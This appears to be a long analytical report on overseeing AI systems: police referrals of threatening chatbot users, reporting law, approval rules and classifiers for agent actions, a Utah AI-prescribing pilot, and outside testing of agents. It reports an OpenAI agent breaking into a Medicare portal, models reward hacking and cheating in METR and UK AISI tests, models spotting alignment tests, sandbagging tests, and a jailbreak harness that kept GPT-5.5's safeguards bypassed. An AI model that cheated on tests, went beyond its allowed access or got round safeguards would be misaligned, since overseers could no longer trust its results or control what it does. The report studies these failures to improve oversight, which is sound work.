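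To support its claim that referrals work, OpenAI links to a report about a 36-year-old farmer in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo. For almost two months, he wrote to ChatGPT about killing his eight-year-old son, attacking other people and ending his own life. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The ministry passed the case to the state police, who arrested him three days later, on June 19. The police had given the case priority because they believed he meant to kill the boy before June 20.

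The investigators consider the referral a success. MDZ's *Le dijo a ChatGPT que quería matar a su hijo*, which carries the BBC's reporting, quotes the head of the state's cybercrime police as saying that everything OpenAI supplied was corroborated at the scene. Police found four bottles of unidentified substances and a knotted rope at the farmer's property. They say he had researched poisons including ricin and reworded his questions to get around ChatGPT's safeguards.

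The farmer denies that he meant to hurt his son, and his lawyer says he was talking nonsense to a chatbot. He spent 54 days in custody and was released on August 13 because of delays in the investigation. Prosecutors had not charged him, and police were still waiting for forensic tests. He must wear an electronic tag and stay away from his son.

The lawyer also objects that OpenAI gave investigators only the farmer's messages, without ChatGPT's replies. Experts quoted in *Ele contou ao ChatGPT que queria matar o filho e foi preso* (Diniz, 2026) stress that the full context of such conversations is needed. This is a serious objection. In the Texas case, ChatGPT reportedly played along and added details of its own. If it did something similar here, messages that read like a plan could be answers to its questions. If ChatGPT instead tried to dissuade the farmer and he persisted, the full conversation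 would look worse for him. A company that makes a referral should send both sides of the relevant exchange.

The rope suggests that he may have been suicidal, as the police noted. That could have justified a quick visit even if he never intended to harm anyone else. It is much less clear that the messages justified 54 days in custody. OpenAI could only decide whether to report him, and the Brazilian authorities decided what to do with the report, so a fair assessment has to judge the two decisions separately. For now, the case shows that a referral can reach police in another country before a suspected date, but not that it saved the boy's life.

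### Parents, trusted contacts and other alternatives

OpenAI can alert a teenager's parents if their accounts are linked. These alerts used to cover only self-harm, but since July 2026 parents also get one if OpenAI closes the teenager's account over violence, according to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026). The company is working on another alert for when it pauses an account because a teenager keeps discussing violence.

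A parent can do things that neither OpenAI nor the police can easily do, such as lock up a gun or talk to the child that evening. They may also know that an apparent attack plan is for a school play. But the alerts reach only parents who have linked accounts, and a teenager who wants to hide something can open another account. The parent may also be the person in danger. Van Rootselaar's first victims included her mother, and the Brazilian messages were about the user's child. Before sending an alert, a company should check whether the conversation mentions family members as targets or describes abuse at home.

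In April, OpenAI announced a trusted contact feature for adults. A user names someone in advance whom the company can notify if the user seems to need support. Notifying that person respects the user's wishes more than calling the police does, and is less likely to make a crisis worse. The feature is more useful for suicidal thoughts than for planned violence, since someone who intends an attack has little reason to sign up.

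A company can also respond without contacting police or family. In October, OpenAI said ChatGPT would be able to end a chat with someone who keeps fixating on violence, and that the company might pause the account after several such chats. A contractor that provides crisis support for OpenAI and Anthropic is developing a service that combines human and chatbot support for users with violent extremist tendencies (The Express Tribune, *Crisis contractor for OpenAI, Anthropic eyes a move to combat extremism*, 2026). This could help people whose statements are worrying but too vague for a referral. However, users can decline the service, so it cannot replace a call to the police about an imminent threat.

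A former dispatcher explains in an article for Police1 that general chatbots cannot phone or text 911, the US emergency number, or silently alert the local dispatch centre. A company therefore needs staff who can locate the user and contact the right police force at any hour.

### Why child abuse reports work differently

US law requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material once they know of it, although it does not require them to search for it. The reports go to NCMEC, the clearinghouse for such cases. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports between January and June 2026, covering 126,226 pieces of content. Anthropic made 15,079 in the same period.

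OpenAI sent NCMEC about 700 reports a day, compared with a little over two police referrals a day in the following quarter. Abuse images are easier to identify and report than threats, so the gap does not mean that OpenAI is neglecting threats. A hash match can often identify an abuse image, which is illegal in itself, while a violent message is usually legal and its importance depends on what the user does next. NCMEC also gives companies a single place to send reports, while a threat may need to go to any one of thousands of police forces around the world.

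The legal duty makes the counts easier to compare between companies, but they do not measure safety. OpenAI's total is more than eight times Anthropic's, which may be because it has more users, its users upload more images, or it detects more. Neither total shows how many reports were correct or helped a child. A law requiring companies to report threats of violence could produce similarly large totals without showing whether anyone was safer.

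Neither company's figures for government requests include the referrals it makes on its own initiative. For example, the 28 emergency requests OpenAI reported for the first half of 2026 are cases in which an agency asked it for data. Both companies could add a line for referrals, with outcomes where known, with little effort.

### What the law requires

US law usually leaves the decision to the company, and company policies often permit disclosure without promising it. According to Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, the OpenAI privacy policy that applied in Canada in June 2025 let the company share personal data with authorities to protect the public. Privacy rules therefore did not obviously prevent OpenAI from referring Van Rootselaar's account, but the policy did not require it to do so.

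Courts could create a duty to report before any legislature does. One plaintiff in the Tumbler Ridge litigation relies on California psychotherapists' duty to protect people whom a patient threatens. According to Field (2026), in *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*, OpenAI replies that it should not have to meet that standard and that the First Amendment, the US guarantee of free speech, protects chatbot conversations. OpenAI has made a similar argument about a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company says it could not have known of the plan and had no duty to warn.

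The comparison with therapists is imperfect because a therapist knows the patient and can ask follow-up questions, while a reviewer reads a stranger's conversation. But OpenAI had more than a stray remark to go on in June 2025, since its staff had read the conversations and some had recommended a referral. A court could limit a duty to report to cases like that, in which trained staff have already judged the threat credible. But that limit would encourage companies to have fewer people read flags if doing so let them avoid the duty. Holding companies liable only for missed attacks would push them to report too much, because few users who get a needless police visit are likely to sue.

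Canada's main proposal, Bill C-34, does not include a duty to report. The government introduced the bill in June 2026. It would require chatbot companies to reduce the risk of harmful content and set up crisis protocols for self-harm, suicide and violence. Karadeglija and Lee (2026), in *Ottawa Moves to Bar Kids Under 16 from Social Media, Regulate Chatbots*, report that it would also create a regulator, the Digital Safety Commission. The bill was still before Parliament in September.

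British Columbia wanted a national threshold for reporting credible threats. The minister responsible, Marc Miller, said that informing the authorities was "a different step" and that OpenAI already had a protocol but had made "an egregious human error", according to Global News' *B.C. calls social media ban for kids 'promising'* (2026). Managers may have misjudged the account, but OpenAI also changed its criteria afterwards, which suggests it thought the rule itself was too strict.

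Hanson's *Mandating "Evidence-Based" Suicide Detection in Chatbots* describes users who may harm themselves, particularly minors, as a main focus of US state legislatures in their 2025 and 2026 sessions. California already requires operators of companion chatbots to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services, according to a California Assembly analysis. A newer California bill, the PAUSE Act, would also cover statements that reasonably indicate an intent to harm other people. Operators would need a system for handling these "credible crisis expressions", according to another Assembly analysis.

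Florida's attorney general is seeking a law that would impose heavy fines, payments to victims and outside monitoring on companies whose chatbots play a role in crimes, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*. The law would punish a company for what its chatbot did, whether or not a reviewer had seen the conversation.

In the European Union, Article 18 of the Digital Services Act already requires a hosting service to promptly tell the authorities when it becomes aware of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. It is less clear how far this duty applies to private conversations with a chatbot. Anthropic treats only certain features of Claude.ai as covered by the act.

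Some laws could also limit referrals. The US Stored Communications Act restricts when services may disclose the contents of users' messages, with an exception for emergencies involving a danger of death or serious injury. In the December ruling on the chat logs, the judge found that OpenAI had not shown that the act applies to ChatGPT. The ruling was about sealing court records, so it does not settle what a company may send to the police.

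### A published escalation policy

Researchers at New York University's Center on Tech Policy propose something between a duty to report and complete discretion, as summarised in the Social Science Research Council's *Between 988 and 911*. Chatbot companies would have to write, publish and follow a violence escalation policy. They would refer credible, specific and imminent threats of serious violence after human review. Companies would decide how to handle material that is concerning but not clearly illegal, and some users in crisis could be referred to the 988 line instead of the police. The proposal includes privacy protections and would not require companies to monitor all conversations. Companies would be judged on whether they carried out their policy in good faith.

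The threshold is narrower than OpenAI's April wording in one respect, because it requires a specific threat, while OpenAI no longer requires a stated target. The threshold might not have led to a referral in June 2025. Mother Jones reported that Van Rootselaar had named a real shopping mall, which is fairly specific, but no public evidence shows that an attack was imminent. The same managers could also still have made the decision.

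Publishing the threshold would still have helped, because the staff who wanted to call the police could have pointed to a written rule, and a regulator could later have checked whether the managers followed it. *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?* (Bruno, 2026) argues that a private threshold leaves the public unable to tell whether the system works. The Canadian law professor Michael Geist also favours openness over compulsory reports in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (2026).

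A published policy would make evasion somewhat easier, since users could learn which statements trigger a referral. A company can reduce this risk by publishing the factors it considers and keeping its detection methods private. Good faith is also a weak test unless somebody outside the company can review individual decisions. Each year, an independent panel could read a random sample of escalated cases with names removed, including cases the company chose not to refer. Diab objects that even an independent body would depend on large-scale monitoring of private conversations. It would, but OpenAI and Anthropic already do this monitoring, and a panel that only checked past decisions would not need to expand it.

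## When should a person approve an agent's action before it runs?

Reviewers usually read a chatbot conversation after the user has the answer. But an agent has to call a tool to move money or delete a file, so a company can hold the call until a person approves it. Holding every call would slow the agent down and tire the approver, so the company has to choose which actions need approval first.

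### Three arrangements

A person can approve every action, approve only the actions that software flags, or read the record afterwards.

| | Harm it can still prevent | How long the agent waits | Attention it uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | Any harm the approver recognises | Until someone answers, at every step | One decision per action |
| Approve flagged actions | Harm that the software flags and the approver recognises | Only at flagged steps | A few decisions per task |
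| Read the record afterwards | Repeats, and damage that someone can still reverse | Not at all | As much as the company chooses to spend |

Suppose an agent takes 200 actions on a task and a person needs 30 seconds to answer each approval prompt. Approving every action adds 100 minutes, and the agent stops whenever the person is away. If the person reviews only the 1% of actions that software flags, they answer two prompts and the agent waits one minute.

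In the invoice case, an approver could have stopped the payment if they had noticed the new account number and called the supplier. Someone reading the record the next day could only have tried to get the money back. But later review works better when the harm comes from a series of steps that each look routine, so a company that uses approvals still needs to read some records afterwards.

### A rule for choosing

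Let *p* be the chance that an action is harmful and *L* the loss that later review could not undo. Let *D* be the cost of the delay and *R* the cost of the reviewer's time. The company should ask for approval when:

*p* × *L* > *D* + *R*

Suppose a customer service agent wants to refund $20. If 1 in 50 such refunds is a mistake and the company never gets the money back, the expected loss is 40 cents. A reviewer paid $30 an hour who spends two minutes on the request costs $1, and making the customer wait might cost another 50 cents in goodwill. Approval would then cost $1.50 to prevent a 40-cent loss, so the agent should issue the refund without asking. Approval would be worth it only if more than 7.5% of refunds were mistakes.

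This treats each refund separately. If someone finds a trick that works on the agent and shares it, the agent could pay 5,000 bad refunds overnight and cost the company $100,000. So the company should also apply the rule to the total, for example by requiring approval once the day's refunds reach twice the usual amount.

Suppose an agent wants to delete a customer database that it has identified as an old copy. There is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it has picked the live one, and losing the live one with no backup would cost $2 million, so the expected loss is $2,000. An engineer's check costs $25 and an hour's delay costs $50, for a total of $75, so the agent should ask for approval. It should ask even if the chance of a mistake were 1 in 25,000, because the expected loss would still be $80.

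A backup that restores everything except the last day's records might reduce *L* to $50,000. The expected loss is then $50, less than the $75 cost of approval. But nobody can estimate *p* well enough to rely on a gap that small, and if *p* were 1 in 500, the expected loss would be $100. The agent would be wise to ask for approval, since database deletions are rare.

 The backup counts only if someone has tried restoring from it and the agent cannot delete it too.

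Companies can also design systems to lower *L*. If a system keeps deleted data for 30 days, or holds payments to new accounts for a day, reviewing actions afterward can prevent losses that would otherwise have to be prevented by requiring approval in advance.

### How people use approval prompts

The rule works only if the approver spots harmful actions. The best evidence on this comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which by default used to ask before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a figure of 97%. These rates don't prove that users were careless, because most commands are safe.

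Anthropic's later article describes a more direct test of attention. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands shown early in a session and about 5% of those shown after 50 or more prompts.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real developer would. Fatigue may not explain the whole decline, since people who click through quickly could reach their 50th prompt sooner. Anthropic published the result to support replacing these prompts with a classifier. Still, the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, and the commands were meant to be obvious.

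With an approver this inattentive, the rule's benefit falls to *p* × *L* × *c*, where *c* is the share of harmful actions the approver catches. If that share is 13.6%, requiring approval for the database deletion saves an expected $272 instead of $2,000. That is still more than the approval costs, but many less serious actions would no longer justify a prompt.

Experienced users approve fewer actions individually. New users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, which reports on an Anthropic study. The share passes 40% by the time users have had about 750 sessions, according to jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy Anthropic*, a summary of the same study. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with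 5% for people with around 10 sessions. They seem to replace some approvals with watching the agent and stepping in, which works only if they can react before the damage is done.

Growing trust is only one possible reason. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), The Greek Courier's repost of the study, notes that manual approval was the default, so some users may have taken time to set the product up as they wanted. People who find the agent unreliable may also quit long before their 750th session.

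Many users turn approval prompts off. By June 2026, almost half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow nearly anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. A company that relies on its staff to approve actions should check how many staff still see the prompts.

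People will read an approval request that comes rarely and describes the whole job. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Many of the plan rejections probably concern taste or approach rather than safety, but they show that users read the plans.

### When a classifier decides what needs a person

Claude Code's auto mode, the default on several of its plans since August 2026, lets the agent read files and edit those inside the project without a check, but sends riskier actions to a classifier. A fast filter first gives a yes-or-no answer, and a slower check reasons through anything the filter would block. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot argue it into approving. Leaving out the explanations could also help human approvers, who also tend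 to follow a model's plausible suggestions.

A blocked agent usually looks for a safer way to do the task. The system brings in a person after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If no person is available, such as when the agent runs inside an automated script, the system ends the process.

Anthropic measured the classifier's false positive rate at 0.4% on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees. If a person reviewed every blocked call, 1,000 harmless calls would produce about four prompts. If one call in 1,000 is harmful and the classifier catches 83% of harmful calls, about one prompt in six would be for a harmful call, compared with one in 1,000 if the person had to approve every call. The approver would therefore have much more reason to pay attention.

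The classifier's miss rate depends heavily on the test. Most of the figures below come from Anthropic, including one based on attacks by the outside tester Apollo Research. The last comes from Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, which reports a stress test of deliberately ambiguous cases.

| Test | Harmful actions missed |
|---|---|
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
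| Apollo's synthetic attacks, after Anthropic's fixes | 7% |
| Dangerous commands in the experiment with testers | 11% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 17% |
| 128 ambiguous scenarios | 81% |

The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 real actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected these actions from sessions in which an employee refused the action or something flagged it later, so the test leaves out harm that nobody noticed. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as authorised by the user. For example, a request to clean up a proposed code change does not clearly authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

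In the experiment, the classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers blocked six that the classifier allowed. Using both would have raised the share caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%. A person adds little by reviewing the same routine commands as the classifier, but could add more by settling questions of consent.

Data from real use support the same conclusion, but more weakly. Anthropic had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions where users approved actions manually and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

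With the classifier, Claude also works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default, according to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. That fits the decision rule, as long as such requests are rare enough for the reviewer to read them properly.

### Utah's staged prescriptions

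A company can also require approval at first and relax the requirement as evidence comes in. Utah is trying this with an app from Nolla Health that issues first-time acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the state approved the pilot in October. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, the AI sends prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them afterwards. After that, physicians check only a sample.

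KDXU's *Utah First to Launch Acne A.I. Prescriptions* describes the last stage as a weekly sample, while HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) describes it as a monthly check of at least 10% of prescriptions.

The AI can prescribe only eight topical medicines, and their most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, so a poor choice usually does little harm. A physician who finds the mistake a week later can usually still correct it. Prior approval would be easier to justify for a drug that could cause lasting injury after one dose.

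Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) explains that moving to the next stage requires more than reaching a set number of patients. Physicians must also agree with at least 95% of the AI's prescriptions, and the AI must catch every case in which the patient does not qualify for the drug. The second condition is strict, but meeting it is weak evidence of reliability because there may be few such patients. If there were five among the first 100 and the AI caught them all, its true miss rate could still be as high as 45%.

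The agreement figure is also less reliable if physicians see the AI's choice before making their own, because some may approve it out of habit, as Claude Code users seem to do. Nolla could test for this by adding a few deliberately wrong prescriptions to the queue and counting how many the physicians catch. It would need a safeguard to keep those prescriptions from reaching a pharmacy.

Sampling in the final stage will find common faults more reliably than rare ones. If the app wrote 1,000 prescriptions a month and physicians read 100, they would have an 87% chance of seeing at least one example of a fault that affected 2% of prescriptions. For a fault that affected one in 1,000, the chance would be about 10%.

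An earlier Utah pilot, in which Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions, has similar stages. Physicians were to review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. About three months after launch, the pilot was still in the first stage, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

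TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. For the other 9%, they wanted more information, such as a lab result. Without advance approval, six or seven of every 100 requests would have led to renewals that physicians would have delayed. The AI referred the remaining 28% of cases to physicians, who judged 31% of those referrals overcautious.

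Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) objects that designs like these make human review episodic. That is true, and it matters most if the product changes after the physicians have stepped back. The health law scholar Michelle Mello warns that vendors may significantly change an accepted tool with less scrutiny than it first received. The pilot should return to its first stage if it gets a new model or a longer list of drugs, because the earlier agreement figures describe a different system.

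### The Medicare portal breach

Reviewing an agent's action afterwards is much less useful when the review comes late. During an internal OpenAI test in June 2026, an agent asked to research medical spending gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on documents released to parliament.

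| Event | Date in Australia | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| The agent enters the portal | June 19 | 0 |
| OpenAI has recorded the incident | By August 12 | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | September 10 | 83 |
| Agency staff see the email | September 11 | 84 |
| The agency confirms the vulnerability | September 15 | 88 |

Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent saw aggregate health statistics and internal file names, that OpenAI found no evidence it had opened patient records, and that the government called the impact relatively minor. But for 12 weeks the agency did not know about a weakness that someone else could have used. If the agent had taken patient records, those patients would have gone just as long without a warning.

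Finding the incident took up about two-thirds of the delay before the email. OpenAI discovered it while searching billions of agent runs, a search it began after another of its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The government's own systems also failed to detect the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), so a company cannot count on the victim to alert it.

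The other 29 days passed between OpenAI's record of the incident and its email. *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* reports OpenAI's statement to ITPro that it was validating and investigating the facts. Some checking is reasonable, since a false alarm would waste the agency's time. But the agency confirmed the weakness within four days of seeing the email, including a weekend, though it had OpenAI's findings to start from. An early warning would have let both organisations investigate at once. OpenAI also sent the email to an inbox for tips from the public, where nobody read it for about a day and a half.

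Nobody could have approved every step in billions of runs, and most steps needed no approval. The decision rule helps identify those that did, provided that *L* includes losses to outsiders. A company that counts only its own losses will ask for approval too rarely, because the owner of a website has no say in how the agent runs. Reading a public page carries almost no risk. When an outside system has refused an agent access and the agent tries to get the same data another way, the chance of harm is much higher, and a person should decide whether it may continue.

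## How does an outside party test an agent?

A company deciding which of its agent's actions need approval is mostly guessing how often the agent gets them wrong. An outside test can replace part of that guess with a measurement. But the result can depend on each of four choices the tester has to make first: what claim the test will support, which version of the system to test, what the agent can access and how much computing power it may use.

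### Starting from a claim

In its May 2026 guidance, OpenAI sorts the claims that outsiders test into three kinds and recommends a different set-up for each. The last column applies them to the invoice agent.

| Claim | Set-up | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Capability: the system can do something | The best harness, tools and budget that a capable user would plausibly have | The agent can process a week's invoices without help |
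| Safeguard strength: the protections withstand an attack | The strongest credible attacker, with a stated budget | The payment monitor stops a fraudster who has a week to prepare |
| Comparison: one system does better than another | The same tasks, scoring and budget, with a shared harness or a fixed set of them | The new model pays fewer fake invoices than the old one |

A test that supports one claim may not support another. If a tester sends the agent ten crude fake invoices and it rejects them all, the company has learned that the agent can spot crude fakes, but not whether it would catch a professional fraudster.

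The company most wants to know how often the agent skips the phone call in ordinary work. That question doesn't fit neatly into any of the rows, since the answer depends on the agent's tendencies as well as its abilities. OpenAI leaves open how outsiders should test for misaligned behaviour and other tendencies, and notes that a harness that supports longer work may also change the kinds of unintended behaviour that appear. Capability is easier to test because the tester can keep improving the set-up, and a single genuine success shows that the agent can do the task. When testing for a tendency, any change to the prompt, the tools or the difficulty may change the tendency itself. The tester has to copy ordinary use closely and repeat the test many times.

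The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) classifies outside work by three purposes: confirmation, robustness and supplementation. The Forum is an association of AI developers. For confirmation, the outsider reruns the developer's tests, reviews their design or checks whether the results justify the conclusions. For robustness, the outsider tests the same safety claims with its own methods, including attacks. For supplementation, the outsider provides expertise or staff that the developer lacks.

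A company may read only that outsiders "assessed" a model, without learning which of these purposes the assessment served. Rerunning a developer's tests can expose coding mistakes or show that small changes in wording alter the score. It is less likely to reveal a harm the developer never thought to test for, which is the main reason to let outsiders choose their own methods.

The tester must then turn the claim into something an agent can attempt. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends starting from a model of the threat. UK AISI does the same, and suggests that if the concern is an inexperienced criminal, the test prompts should reflect that inexperience. A fraudster attacking the invoice agent might know a supplier's name and when it sends bills but have no access to the company's records. The tester should therefore be able to send the agent any email but not edit the supplier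 database.

### Fixing the version and the access

The tester and the developer need to agree on exactly which system to test, including its tools, prompts and safeguards. When the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested ChatGPT Agent in 2025, it used early access to learn how the system worked and later attacked the released version, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). This order suits a deployed product because weaknesses may disappear or emerge between prototype and release.

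Testers often have little time to examine a model before its release. UK AISI has considered doing most of the testing on an earlier "proxy" model that resembles the final one, but nobody has settled how similar the two must be for the results to apply to the final model.

Testers should leave an agent's safeguards on when evaluating a claim about those safeguards. For a capability claim, they usually want the safeguards off, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done the task. UK AISI therefore asks developers for a version of the model that does not refuse harmful requests, along with the version they plan to release. Any other access depends on the agreement between the tester and the developer.

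### Building the tasks

Cyber tests often use capture the flag, in which the agent has to find a hidden string of characters on a target computer. Scoring is easy, since the agent either returns the string or doesn't. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025), a talk, explains why the institute moved from public puzzles of this kind to cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with several operating systems and defensive tools. The puzzles were too simple and unrealistic, and were a poor guide to how an agent would perform against defenders who are watching for it.

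Realistic tasks take more work to check. In the cyber part of the 2025 international exercise described earlier, Seah and colleagues found that agents ran into faults in the virtual machines on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. The tasks could still be solved, but the faults may have lowered the scores. If an agent failed 50 of 100 tasks and met faults in 20 of those failures (40%), its success rate without the faults could be anywhere from 50% to 70%.

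A tester can catch many faults in its tasks by having a person solve each one first. It should also use new or private tasks, because a model may have seen a public task and its answer in training, or an agent with a browser may look the answer up. UK AISI improves its prompts and tools on one set of tasks and scores agents on another, so that it doesn't tune the set-up to the test.

UK AISI writes down its methods, scoring rules and the general form of its conclusions before it gets access to the model. This practice, called preregistration, saves time when a release is close and makes it harder to choose a favourable way of counting after seeing the results.

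### Choosing the harness and the budget

Agents read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, so testers often set the budget in tokens. OpenAI reports that when UK AISI raised the budget on a cyber range from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still improving at the highest budget. A tester who had stopped at 10 million tokens could have badly underestimated the agent's abilities, even while accurately reporting what it did in the test.

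Raising the token limit does not always improve an agent's results. Seah and colleagues doubled the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens for two open models on simpler cyber benchmarks and saw almost no additional successes. One model stopped early, and the other continued but made little use of the extra tokens. Seah and colleagues recommend trying several limits on a comparable model before the main test and choosing one beyond the point where the gains level off. If the gains never level off, the score is a lower bound on capability.

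The harness can have a similar effect. GPT-5.5 did better on OpenAI's cyber ranges when its harness used compaction, which condenses the record of a long task while keeping the important parts. OpenAI asks outside testers of its models' capabilities to include at least one baseline in Codex, its own coding agent. This is sensible if customers use Codex, though OpenAI also benefits if its product becomes the standard. For the invoice agent, the most relevant harness is the one the company runs.

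Attackers build harnesses too. UK AISI's experts used Codex to build one that kept a successful jailbreak in place across a long exchange with GPT-5.5, and it worked on all the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied. Testing one hostile prompt at a time could have made the safeguards look stronger than they were. But testers would exaggerate the risk if they gave the attacker more time or money than any real attacker would spend.

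OpenAI also recommends reporting the expected cost of a successful attack when attempts can be repeated. If a fraudster spends $2 on each fake invoice and 2% of them work, a successful fraud costs $100 on average. If the company's payments are typically larger than that, the fraud is profitable even though the agent has a 98% pass rate.

### Running and scoring

Because an agent may respond differently each time, the tester has to run each task more than once. The joint exercise used a baseline of ten attempts per task. To rule out a failure rate above 1% with 95% confidence, the tester would need about 300 runs of the invoice agent without a failure. Those runs also have to be reasonably independent. Ten repeats of 30 invoices provide less information than 300 different invoices, because an agent that handles an invoice well once will probably handle it well again.

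Code can check whether money went to the wrong account, but other failures need judgement, and testers often leave that to another model. In the fraud and data-leak tests run by Seah and colleagues, the two AI judges disagreed with the human readers about 23% and 28% of the time, and were more lenient than the humans in most languages. Newer judges may do better, but testers should still check a sample by hand. They should also count refusals separately.

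A score can also be wrong because of reward hacking, in which the agent finds a way to get credit without doing the task. The best-documented examples come from METR's "time horizon" tests. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day, and measures how consistently the model completes each one. METR then estimates the task length, measured by how long a person would need, at which the model would succeed half the time.

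If a model completes 90% of half-hour tasks, 70% of two-hour tasks and 50% of six-hour tasks, its 50% time horizon is six hours. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) notes that this is not how long the model can keep running. The model might finish a six-hour task in minutes, and it will still fail some of the short ones. The result comes from software tasks, so it's a poor guide to how well an agent handles invoices.

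According to OpenAI, GPT-5.4's successes at first implied a time horizon of about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of these successes came from reward hacking, and excluding them lowered the estimate to about 6 hours. In June 2026, METR (2026) detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested in the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

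| How METR treats runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these estimates robust. The top of the middle range, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work, but the longest tasks take a person about a day. Excluding the runs with cheating removed all data for several of the long tasks most useful for measuring a strong model.

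Counting cheating as failure measures how much the model does within the rules, but may understate its ability, since it might have solved the task properly if it hadn't found a shortcut. Counting cheating as success gives the model credit for finding the answer key. A company about to connect a model to its payment system might learn more from the cheating rate than from any of the three estimates.

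### Reading the trajectories

Testers find this kind of cheating by reading what the agent did. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model the institute checked in cyber tests sometimes tried to cheat, for example by searching online for solutions or attacking a system that was not the target. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts the number of models at five and GPT-5.4's rate of attempted cheating at 14.1%. UK AISI believes that none of the attempts inflated its published results.

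Asking an agent afterwards is an unreliable way to check for cheating. Models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, though they may sometimes have misunderstood the rules. Their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating. In some cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

A test with 100 tasks and ten attempts at each produces 1,000 trajectories. At half an hour each, reading them all would take 500 hours, so most testers need software to choose which ones people read first, as companies do with flagged outputs. Successes on the hardest tasks should be among the first, since a few false ones can change the result a lot. UK AISI uses an AI monitor to search the trajectories, and its staff also read transcripts by hand for every capability test it publishes. The monitor may miss cases, so the rates it produces are minimums.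 CAISI has built a tool to search its old transcripts for cheating, after finding that agents can use their tools to cheat.

### When the agent recognises the test

An agent may behave well because it recognises a test. OpenAI reports that Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. Apollo put the model in a situation where it understood that a high score might lead its developer to remove some of its abilities or block its release. GPT-5.5 still scored 100% on two sets of questions and 99.6% on another task.

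Apollo also read the model's reasoning. It found moderate or stronger signs that the model recognised an alignment test in 52% of the samples with the threatened consequences and in none of the comparison samples. The threat itself seems to have led the model to recognise the test.

This makes the near-perfect scores less reassuring. A model that recognises a test of its honesty has a reason to answer honestly that it might not have elsewhere. The model also answered almost all of the other 48% of samples correctly, which offers some reassurance. But models do not write down everything that affects their answers, so it may have recognised the test in some of those samples too without Apollo being able to tell. The result is decent evidence that GPT-5.5 does not readily sandbag in tests like this one, but weaker evidence about how it behaves when it does not suspect a test.

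An agent's suspicion that it is being tested can greatly lower the measured failure rate. Suppose the invoice agent skips the phone call 10% of the time when it treats an invoice as real, and never when it suspects a test. The tester will measure a failure rate of 5% if the agent suspects a test in half of the runs, and zero if it suspects one in every run.

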